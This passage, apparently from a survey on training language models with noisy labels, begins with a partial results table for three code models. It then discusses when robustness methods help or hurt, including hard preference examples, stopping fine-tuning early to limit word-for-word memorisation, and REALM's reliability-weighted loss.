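| CodeLlama-7B | −2.47 | −0.21 | never pays | +3.2 | +9.6 | always pays |
| StarCoder2-7B | −0.20 | +0.89 | 18% | −4.3 | +6.2 | 41% |
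| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +1.07 | +6.85 | always pays | +2.4 | +7.5 | always pays |

The same method is always worthwhile in some settings and never in others, sometimes for the same model on different tasks. The KL penalty was just as uneven, helping slightly with Faroese questions but preventing the model from learning redefined arithmetic. A developer would therefore need to measure how much accuracy on good examples is lost on their own task. The figures for the purpose task are also rough, because its test set contained only 88 software changes.

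### Protection that improves clean performance

The protected model did better in four of the table's ten clean comparisons, possibly because "clean" here means only that the researchers added no errors. The code summaries came from public repositories, where descriptions do not always match the code, so the method may have removed real mistakes. NMTune also improved models with no added pretraining noise, and typing errors in training data sometimes raised scores slightly.

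Difficult examples can also do harm even when their labels are right. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied data that teach a model which of two answers people prefer, and found that the hardest examples lowered performance. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, which suggests that most of them were not mislabelled. The paper proposes filtering out the hardest examples.

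Preventing some kinds of memorisation reduces accuracy less than preventing others. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters and found that they often began to memorise passages word for word well before reaching their best test performance. Stopping training when short overlaps with the training text became common reduced this memorisation with little loss of performance. The loss may have been small because a model can retain a rare fact without reproducing the passage it came from.

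A method can also be designed to revert to ordinary training when the data are good. REALM's loss (Ghiasvand and colleagues) becomes the ordinary training loss when every annotator's estimated reliability reaches 1.
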